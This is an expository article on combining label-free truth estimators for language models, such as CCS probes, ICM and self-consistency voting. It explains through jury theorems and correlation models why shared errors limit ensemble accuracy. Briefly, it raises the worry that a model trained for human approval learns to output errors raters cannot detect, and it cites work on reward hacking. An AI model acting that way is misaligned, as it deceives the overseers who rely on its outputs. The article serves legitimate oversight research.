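# When combining label-free truth estimators fails because their errors are correlated

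## What label-free truth estimators are and why people combine them

A label-free truth estimator scores statements as true or false without training on truth labels for the task at hand. Most current estimators work on large language models. Such a model absorbs a great deal of knowledge from the text it learns to predict, but its output does not always agree with that knowledge. Estimators try to recover this knowledge from the model's internal activity or from how well its answers fit together.

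Every estimator makes mistakes, and without labels the user cannot see where. People often guard against this by running several estimators and combining their outputs, much as a forecaster averages several forecasts. This helps if the estimators are wrong about different statements, but any mistakes they share remain in the combined result, and the estimators' agreement makes those mistakes look well supported.

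### When nobody can supply the labels

Developers normally make a model accurate at a task by training it on examples that people have labelled, but people label some tasks poorly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of specialised physics problems with objective answers, on which people who hold or are studying for a doctorate can err as much as 40% of the time. Training a model to win human approval is also unsafe, because the model may learn to output errors that the raters cannot detect. This worry led Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, to look for truth inside the model instead.

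Researchers have mostly tried two responses. Unsupervised elicitation uses no truth labels and searches for a labelling that the model's own knowledge supports. Easy-to-hard training uses labels only from an easier task that people can check, in the hope that what the model or probe learns carries over to harder tasks. (A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations.) In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) treat the two as competing solutions to the same problem, but also as methods that could be combined, since each might compensate for the other's failures.

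The case for easy-to-hard training rests largely on a measure that Hase and colleagues call the supervision gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each of the three terms is the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy labels, after training on hard labels, or without training. If the model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard labels and 58% after training on easy labels, then training on easy labels has recovered 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100% on four question sets, which ranged from third-grade science to college-level subjects.

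Later work is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them, split each dataset into ten bins of rising difficulty, and trained on one bin at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less on more distant ones, where the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, correlated weakly with what models find hard, so a step up that looks small to a person may be large for a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes transfer well among simple factual tasks but poorly from those to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt.

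### Probes that need no labels

Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs. For each question $q_i$, the user appends "Yes" to get $x_i^+$ and "No" to get $x_i^-$. One of the two must be true and the other false. The user runs the model on both and records a vector of activations for each.

The most obvious difference between the two vectors is the final word. To remove it, the user subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. A linear probe then maps each adjusted vector to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms small, averaged over all pairs:

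$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

The consistency term penalises a pair whose probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The sum is 1.1, so the consistency term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A useless probe can minimise either term alone. Outputting 0.5 for everything makes the consistency term 0 but the confidence term 0.25, while outputting 0 for everything makes the confidence term 0 but the consistency term 1. To answer a new question, the user averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and answers "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5.

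CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the same models directly, with their answers rebalanced to be half "yes" and half "no", gave 67.2%. A supervised classifier on the same activations reached 83.7%, so the activations held a good deal of usable information that CCS did not recover.

A simpler probe does almost as well. Take the difference between the two adjusted vectors in each pair, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is their first principal component, and the sign of a difference along it gives the verdict. Burns and colleagues measured 70.1% for this version. At first sight nothing connects variance with truth, but EleutherAI, an AI research group, pointed out a link through a familiar identity. If $A$ is the score of the "Yes" version and $B$ the score of the "No" version, then

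$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

A direction that makes the left side large therefore tends to produce scores that spread widely and move in opposite directions within a pair. The opposite movement is a loose form of the consistency that CCS explicitly requires.

The two probes are similar enough that they can make the same mistake, which matters when combining them. Both read the same activations and reward much the same pattern, and neither objective refers to truth. Any prominent feature that flips between the two halves of a pair can therefore satisfy both objectives, and CCS does sometimes learn such features.

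### Letting the model label the data itself

Other estimators leave the activations alone and use the model's predictions. The best known is internal coherence maximization, or ICM, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

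The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model assigns to each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, giving every statement the same label could score well.

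A realistic dataset has too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it draws an example, gives it the label the model considers most probable given the other labelled examples, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. If the score has risen, ICM keeps the new label. If the score has fallen by an amount $\Delta$, ICM keeps the label with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ drops during the search, so ICM accepts lower scores more readily early on than later. It can also draw the same example again and correct an early mistake. The user then trains the model on the finished labels or puts them in a prompt.

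*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this method should find the truth, in which coherence acts as a preference for labellings that the pretrained model can describe briefly. On that account, the method succeeds when the true labelling is also the one that comes most naturally to the model. Wen and colleagues tested a case where it is not. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

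On standard datasets it did very well. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, that Wen and colleagues obtained with Llama 3 models.

| Dataset and task | CCS | ICM | Training on dataset labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this claim, often a popular misconception, true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

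The Alpaca labels came from single human annotators, which helps explain how a method without labels could beat them.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked how much of this machinery was necessary. Their main alternative was bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first labels the examples with no demonstrations, then labels them again using prompts that contain eight of its own answers as demonstrations. The final prompt contains 128 of the newly labeled examples. This method and others that need similarly little compute nearly matched training on correct labels on these datasets when the training sets were small. On Alpaca, a single demonstration with a random label came within one percentage point of a prompt full of correctly labeled demonstrations, so part of the gain seems to come from showing the model the format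 of the task.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. A user with no labels would not have known to stop at the peak. The search was also slow, because each step re-examines the whole labelled set. It took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labels for 1,000 took about 40 minutes.

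All these scores come from favourable conditions. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the datasets contain about as many true statements as false ones, every item has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth does. Canavan and colleagues argue that real uses will often break these conditions, and that a failure could go unnoticed because the user has no labels to check the results against.

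### Self-consistency

Self-consistency needs only one model and repeated sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked answers to each question, with enough randomness to vary the reasoning, and kept only the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

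They described the method as a "self-ensemble", and it is probably the clearest example of an ensemble whose members tend to be wrong on the same questions. The samples are drawn independently, but they all come from one model, so when that model's most probable answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows formally that voting removes random variation exponentially fast as samples accumulate but leaves systematic bias unchanged.

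When newer models reason at length, their wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on; for the smaller model on one set of maths problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This did little net harm to voting, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the model mostly got wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

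### Which end of the scale means "true"

A prompted model answers in words, so "True" means true, but most unsupervised probes only sort statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. For example, if a CCS probe's probabilities sum to 1 on every pair, replacing each $p$ with $1 - p$ reverses every verdict but leaves both loss terms unchanged. The principal component has the same ambiguity because a direction and its opposite capture equal variance.

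In experiments, researchers usually use labels to decide which of a probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues report the better of the two possible accuracies, and Canavan and colleagues choose the orientation with the higher AUROC, the probability that a random true item outscores a random false one. Either rule prevents a probe from scoring below chance on the data used to set its orientation, which makes weak probes look slightly better than they are. Burns and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no labels. If two statements land in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements as reliably as that of simple ones.

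Choosing the orientation of a single probe is one yes-or-no decision. Orientation matters more in an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several estimators into one answer, because two good probes with opposite orientations cancel when averaged. The user must therefore align the estimators with one another first and then orient the ensemble as a whole.

### Combining members, and what counts as success

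Estimators can be combined in three basic ways. In voting, each estimator outputs "true" or "false" and the user takes the majority answer. In score averaging, each outputs a number and the user takes the mean, so one confident estimator can outweigh two less confident ones. In selection, the user keeps only one estimator. CCS already includes a selection step. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. This requires no labels, but a low loss shows only that the probe is consistent and confident.

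How well any of these methods can work depends on which items its members get wrong. Each member has an error indicator, a variable equal to 1 when the member is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right. The indicator's average over all items is the member's error rate, and the correlation between two members' indicators measures how far their mistakes coincide.

Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which nearly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%. If the three instead make identical errors, the correlation between any two members' errors is 1. The majority is then wrong whenever any one member is wrong, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Each member's accuracy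 is the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell from accuracy alone which case applies.

The members in this example are equally accurate, but members usually differ, and then "the ensemble helps" can mean two things. It can mean that the ensemble beats the average member, which is the accuracy a user could expect from picking one at random, or that it beats the best member, which a user with labels would have picked. Beating the best member is much harder, even with independent errors. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, well above the average of 70% but well below the best member's 90%. A user without labels may still be glad of the 79.2%, since they can't tell which member is best.

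Both outcomes occur in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) weighted the votes of nine small models by reliabilities estimated from agreement alone. On 1,560 questions, this ensemble outperformed the best single model, even when that model had a matched amount of self-consistency sampling. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to the weighting alone.

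## When a majority vote beats its best member

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a jury is to reach the correct verdict by majority vote, and his result remains the standard argument for combining several judgements. Later writers extended it to jurors who differ in ability or who tend to make the same mistakes. Their results apply to any voters that choose between two answers, including label-free truth estimators.

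### Condorcet's theorem

In Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number $n$ of voters answer a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with $n$ and approaches 1.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing vote was decided by one vote. Two correct newcomers would then overturn a wrong majority, and two mistaken newcomers would overturn a correct one. If voters are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the helpful change is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as the harmful one. This ratio is 4 for voters who are right 80% of the time. For voters who are right less than half the time, it is below 1, so each added pair makes the majority less accurate.

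Adding voters raises the accuracy of a majority vote slowly when each voter is weak. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues calculated in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* that if independent voters are each 60% accurate, a majority vote is 64.8% accurate with three voters and 73.3% accurate with nine. If the nine voters are each 80% accurate, the vote is 98.0% accurate.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, applied the theorem to people who put one question to several AI systems. They point out that disagreement is normal even in an ideal panel. With 20 independent advisers at 90%, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet on about 61% of questions at least two advisers stand on each side. Unanimity is reassuring under independence: $K$ equally accurate advisers who all agree are right with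 probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

which is 98.5% for three advisers at 80%. Advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independence predicts.

### When members differ in accuracy

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally accurate. The members of the earlier panel were 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, and their majority vote scored 79.2%. The vote differs from the best member's answer only when the two weaker members agree against it. The probability that the best member is wrong and both others are right is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$, while the probability that it is right and both others are wrong is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. The vote therefore scores 10.8 percentage points lower than the best member alone.

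The same comparison gives a general test for three independent members. If each accuracy $p$ is converted to odds, $p/(1-p)$, the vote beats the best member when the product of the other two members' odds exceeds the best member's odds. A best member with 90% accuracy has odds of 9, so if the other two are as accurate as each other, each needs odds above 3, which means an accuracy above 75%.

Weighted votes repair the problem. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common and that each member is as accurate on one kind as on the other. By Bayes' rule, a "true" vote from a member with accuracy $p_i$ multiplies the odds that the statement is true by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "false" vote divides the odds by the same number. If the errors are independent, these factors multiply across members, so their logarithms add. The best rule is therefore a vote in which each member has the weight

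$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The member at 90% gets a weight of 2.20 and each member at 60% gets 0.41. Two members at 60% cannot outweigh the one at 90%, so the weighted vote always matches the best member and is right 90% of the time. It would take six members at 60%, all in agreement, to overrule the best member. Adding that many barely helps, since a weighted vote of one member at 90% and six at 60% is right about 90.1% of the time. Setting these weights requires knowing the members' accuracies, which normally requires labels.

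Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if errors are independent and the user combines the votes optimally, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate members available. With optimal combination, replacing one of them with a weaker member for variety can therefore help only if errors are dependent.

With equal votes, a large enough group can still catch up with its best member. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, review a theorem they credit to Boland that replaces Condorcet's assumption of equal accuracy with a condition on average accuracy. If errors are independent and the average accuracy stays above 1/2 by a fixed amount, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. However, it takes about 40 independent members at 60% accuracy for their majority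 to match one member at 90%.

They also warn against crediting diversity when a mixed group votes better than a uniform one with the same average accuracy, as it usually does. The panel at 90%, 60% and 60% scores 79.2%, while three members at 70% score 78.4%, but the gain comes from the strong member. The best possible panel of three with an average of 70% has two members who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time. The first two always form a correct majority, so the third contributes nothing.

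### Following a shared leader

The simplest model of dependent votes adds an opinion leader. In the version Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, the leader does not vote and is exactly as accurate as the voters. Each voter copies the leader's answer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges independently. The leader need not be a person, since any influence that pushes several voters towards the same answer has the same effect.

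In this model a voter's overall accuracy is still $p$, but it depends on the leader. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability $p + \pi(1-p)$. When the leader is wrong, the figure falls to $p(1-\pi)$. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, used these two probabilities to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between any two votes, with the true answer fixed:

$$\rho = \pi^2$$

Voters who each copy the leader half the time have a correlation of only 0.25. If they and the leader are each right 80% of the time overall, the voters are right 90% of the time when the leader is right and 40% when the leader is wrong. A majority vote of three such voters is right 84.8% of the time, and a vote of five is right 85.7% of the time. Adding more voters after that lowers accuracy. A very large group is almost always right when the leader is right and almost always wrong when the leader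 is wrong, so its accuracy falls back toward 80%, the accuracy of a single voter.

If the leader's influence is weak enough that $p(1-\pi)$ exceeds 1/2, voters are still more often right than wrong when the leader errs, and a large group overcomes the leader's mistakes. At 80% accuracy this requires $\pi$ below 0.375, or a correlation below about 0.14. At 60% accuracy the correlation must stay below about 0.03. For a large panel of weak members, a correlation that looks negligible can therefore make the difference between approaching perfect accuracy and gaining nothing.

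The effect of jury size depends on how the errors come to be correlated. In a different model, Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can reduce its accuracy up to a certain size and improve it beyond that, which is the reverse of the pattern under a strong leader. A user who knows only that errors are positively correlated therefore cannot tell whether adding another member will help.

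### Common causes and the limit for large groups

An opinion leader is an example of a common cause, meaning a factor that affects more than one vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives others: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and surroundings such as noise or heat that affect everyone's judgement. Common causes correlate votes even when voters cannot influence one another, as in a secret ballot. Likewise, running each estimator without access to the others' outputs does not make their errors independent.

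*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) identifies which causes a jury theorem must hold fixed for votes to be independent. Most versions of Condorcet's theorem assume conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one member's vote carries no information about another's. This assumption is safe only if the truth is the sole common cause of the votes. In one of the paper's examples, sunny weather makes jurors more lenient. Even among cases where the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit raises the probability that the sun is shining, and therefore the probability that other jurors acquit too. Independence requires fixing all the common causes, including the weather and the truth, which Dietrich and Spiekermann together call "the problem". Votes are independent given the problem, provided that voters do not influence one another and that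 the truth does not itself depend on facts that different voters have separately observed.

But holding the common causes fixed makes it harder to justify the theorem's other assumption, competence, which is that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that independence and competence are plausible for different kinds of probability. Judges are presumably right more often than not across all criminal trials, but their errors are correlated because some trials have misleading evidence. Within one trial, where the evidence is fixed, their votes may be independent, but we can't assume that each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If an innocent defendant confesses to protect someone else, for example, most judges will probably convict.

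An observer also cannot easily check whether a given trial is of this kind. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, the observer may expect most judges to convict. The judges are then very likely right if the defendant is guilty and very likely wrong if not. To tell which, the observer would need to know whether the defendant is guilty, which is what the vote was meant to determine. Users of label-free estimators are in much the same position, since they can see how strongly the members lean towards an answer but not whether it is correct.

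Once the common causes are fixed, however, the behaviour of a large group is easy to derive. Let $c$ be the probability that a typical voter is right about a particular question, given everything that affects the voters jointly. The votes on that question are then independent, and by the law of large numbers the share of correct votes approaches $c$. If $c$ is above 1/2, a large majority is almost certainly right. If $c$ is below 1/2, it is almost certainly wrong. Averaging over questions gives

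$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P(\text{majority right}) = P\left(c > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(c = \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

So the accuracy of a very large group is the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which the voter is guessing. The typical voter's average accuracy doesn't determine the group's accuracy. A very large group will almost never err if each voter has a 51% chance of being right on every question, but a group of voters with higher average accuracy can err often.

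Voters with a competence of 0.95 on 60% of questions and 0.45 on the remaining 40% are each right $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 75\%$ of the time. A majority vote of three is right on 99.3% of the easier questions and 42.5% of the harder ones, or 76.6% overall. Adding more voters can barely improve accuracy on the easier questions, where the vote is already nearly perfect, and steadily lowers it on the harder ones.

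| Number of voters | Easier questions (60%) | Harder questions (40%) | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 42.5% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 40.7% | 76.2% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 66.2% |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 60% |

All the voters are equally accurate, so the best member also scores 75%. A vote of three slightly beats it, but a vote of 11 does not. A single voter gets 45% of the harder questions right, whereas a very large group gets none. Self-consistency is close to this case. With two possible answers, the accuracy of a majority vote over a very large number of samples equals the share of questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time.

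Adding voters makes the majority less accurate in this example, even though each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on most questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that if competence is $p$ on easy questions and $1-p$ on hard ones, adding voters helps whenever easy questions outnumber hard ones. For instance, if voters have competence 0.8 on three quarters of questions and 0.2 on the rest, one voter is right 65% of the time, a majority of three 69.8%, and a majority of a very large group 75%. They warn that the result fails when the two competences are at unequal distances from 1/2, as 0.95 and 0.45 are.

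One argument for expecting easy questions to outnumber hard ones is that voters who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse all their answers. But noticing this requires feedback, which users without labels may never get.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The large-group formula requires a competence for every question, which users do not have. A natural substitute is the correlation between members' errors. In a theorem from 1992, Ladha used it to put a lower bound on the accuracy of a majority vote. For $n$ members with equal accuracy $p > 1/2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the bound in Arrhenius and Markström's statement becomes

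$$P(\text{majority right}) \geq \frac{(p - \frac12)^2}{(p - \frac12)^2 + p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

If $\rho$ shrinks towards zero as the group grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 and Condorcet's conclusion holds again. Pivato (2017) proves a much more general version in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showing that with a suitable voting rule, large groups converge on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small. If $\rho$ stays fixed, the bound levels off below 1. For example, if each member is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.375, the bound never rises above 60%.

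Such a bound is only a worst case, and the vote's actual accuracy is often far from it. Three members who are each 60% accurate show how much the result can vary with the dependence between their errors. Together they average 1.2 errors per question, and the vote is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same question. Errors therefore do the most harm in pairs, where they can make the vote wrong on 60% of questions and leave it 40% accurate. They do the least harm when only one member errs on a question, because the other two outvote it. With an average of 1.2 errors per question, some questions must have more than one. In the best case, all three members err together on 10% of questions and exactly one errs on each of the rest, so the vote is 90% accurate.

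Kuncheva and colleagues found these limits by listing all 28 ways in which three members could each be right on six of ten questions. The vote beat the 64.8% expected under independence in 12 of them and fell below the members' own 60% in five. These counts are not probabilities, because nobody knows how often each pattern arises in practice. The same reasoning gives limits for more accurate members.

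| Accuracy of each of three members | Lowest vote accuracy | Vote accuracy if independent | Highest vote accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 64.8% | 90% |
| 70% | 55% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 89.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 85% | 97.2% | 100% |

Reaching the upper limit generally requires members whose errors are negatively correlated. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) found that the largest improvements occur when every pair of members has the same negative dependence. *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors* (Ruta and Gabrys, 2002) describes such members as very unlikely in real classification problems. People who combine estimators should usually expect positive correlation.

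Most of the uncertainty remains even when the error correlation is known exactly. For example, each of the following patterns is possible for three members that are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of exactly 0.375 between every pair.

| Pattern | No errors | One error | Two errors | Three errors | Vote is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors alone or in threes | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
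| Mixed | 65% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Errors only in pairs | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

In all three patterns any two given members are both wrong on 10% of questions, which is what fixes the correlation. With $J$ for this shared error rate and $T$ for the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member errs, the vote is wrong with probability

$$3J - 2T$$

because adding up the three pairs counts each all-wrong question three times instead of once. Independent errors have $J = 0.04$ and $T = 0.008$, which gives the familiar 10.4%. With $J$ at 0.1 the result runs from 10% to 30%, depending on $T$. At one end, three positively correlated members vote slightly better than three independent ones. At the other, they do as badly as any three members at 80% possibly can.

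For a fixed pairwise correlation, the vote is more accurate when the all-wrong rate is higher. Two errors are enough to make the vote wrong, so a third error on the same question does no further harm. The same errors could make the vote wrong more often if they were spread in pairs across several questions. Similarly, in Kuncheva and colleagues' patterns, the vote can be 40%, 60% or 80% accurate when each member is 60% accurate and every pair has an error correlation of about 0.17. Kaniovski also found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on a jury's accuracy. In the example with members at 80%, an all-wrong rate of 9.8% would make the vote wrong 10.4% of the time, the same as if the errors were independent.

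In each of the three patterns, the members are unanimous on 70% of questions and split two to one on the other 30%. If half the statements are true, and members err in the same way on true and false ones, each combination of votes has the same frequency in all three patterns. No analysis of unlabelled votes, however many there are, can then distinguish a majority vote that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 30% of the time.

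The patterns would call for opposite decisions on a split vote. When errors occur alone or in threes, the majority is right on every split, but one in seven unanimous answers is wrong. When errors occur only in pairs, the dissenter is right on every split, and every unanimous answer is right. Someone who knew that errors came only in pairs could avoid every mistake by siding with the dissenter on splits, but equal voting makes no use of how errors are related. Turkmen and colleagues make a related, general point that dependence between errors can carry information about the true answer, which a user who understands the structure of that dependence may be able to exploit.

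### The error floor of a Gaussian copula

More definite predictions require an assumption about how members come to err together. Turkmen and colleagues assume a Gaussian copula, a model that describes dependence separately from each member's accuracy. In its simplest form, every question has a hidden score $U$, shared by all members, that represents how easy the question is. Each member $j$ also has a private random score $\xi_j$. Both kinds of score follow a standard normal distribution, and the model combines them as

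$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

A member errs when $Z_j$ falls below a threshold chosen to match the member's error rate. For a member with 80% accuracy, the threshold is $-0.84$, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 20% of the time.

Here $\rho$ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the hidden scores, and it is larger than the correlation between the errors themselves. At 80% accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56, and an error correlation of 0.375 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.61. Comparing published figures therefore requires knowing which kind of correlation each figure is.

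A given correlation allows many patterns of shared error, and the model specifies one of them. For three members with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.375, it implies that all three are wrong on about 6.5% of questions and the majority vote is wrong on about 17%. That is better than the 20% error rate of a single member but clearly worse than the 10.4% for a vote among three independent members.

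For a very large ensemble, the copula is a special case of the common-cause limit. Once $U$ is fixed, the members' errors are independent. If $U$ is low enough, each member is more likely wrong than right, and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. This happens when $\sqrt{\rho}\,U$ lies below the threshold. For members with accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of the ensemble therefore approaches

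$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Turkmen and colleagues prove that this is a floor for the best possible rule as well as for the majority vote. Better weights cannot lower it, and neither can more members of the same kind.

| Latent correlation | Error floor for members at 80% |
| --- | --- |
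| 0.2 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |

With a latent correlation of 0.8, a majority vote of unlimited members, each 80% accurate, is just under 83% accurate. A single member with 85% accuracy beats the whole ensemble. Adding that member to the panel with an equal vote would not help, because the other members would far outnumber it.

The formula assumes that all members have the same accuracy and that all pairs are equally correlated, which is not true of real models. Turkmen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate latent correlation to each pair of 12 language models, using 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from medical exam questions in the MedMCQA dataset. The average latent correlation was 0.55. The fit reproduced how often each pair erred together, which was expected because they chose the correlations to match those frequencies. The copula also closely predicted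 the distribution of how many of the 12 models erred at once. This is a harder test because pairwise correlations alone don't determine that distribution, and the close match makes the copula a reasonable description of these particular models.

Voting had little room to improve on a single model in these experiments. Individual models were 91% to 96% accurate at judging whether a reviewer liked a film, and their average latent correlation was 0.90. At that correlation, the error floor for members with 94% accuracy is about 5.1%, compared with 6% for a single member. On the medical questions, the best ensemble, five models chosen using labels, had an average error rate of 16.3%. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one of the runs.

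## When averaging scores beats the best member

Many label-free estimators produce graded scores, such as the probability that a CCS probe assigns to a statement, and a user can average these scores instead of counting votes. Economists have long combined forecasts of inflation or growth this way, and they have worked out when an average is more accurate than its best member.

To apply the theory, let $y$ equal 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A member that gives a true statement a score of 0.8 has an error of $-0.2$. Forecasters usually judge a member by its mean squared error, which they call the Brier score when the forecasts are probabilities. If the errors average to zero, the mean squared error equals their variance $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma$ measures their spread. The correlation $\rho$ is between the signed errors of two scores, not between the error indicators of two verdicts.

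### How many independent members an average is worth

Suppose that each of $n$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Independent members would give $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated average is therefore as precise as an average of

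$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members. This is the effective number of votes. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same expression in 1965 for surveys, in which people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. When $\rho$ is positive, the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many members the user adds.

| Error correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
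| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low". They are low for language models too. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine language-model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

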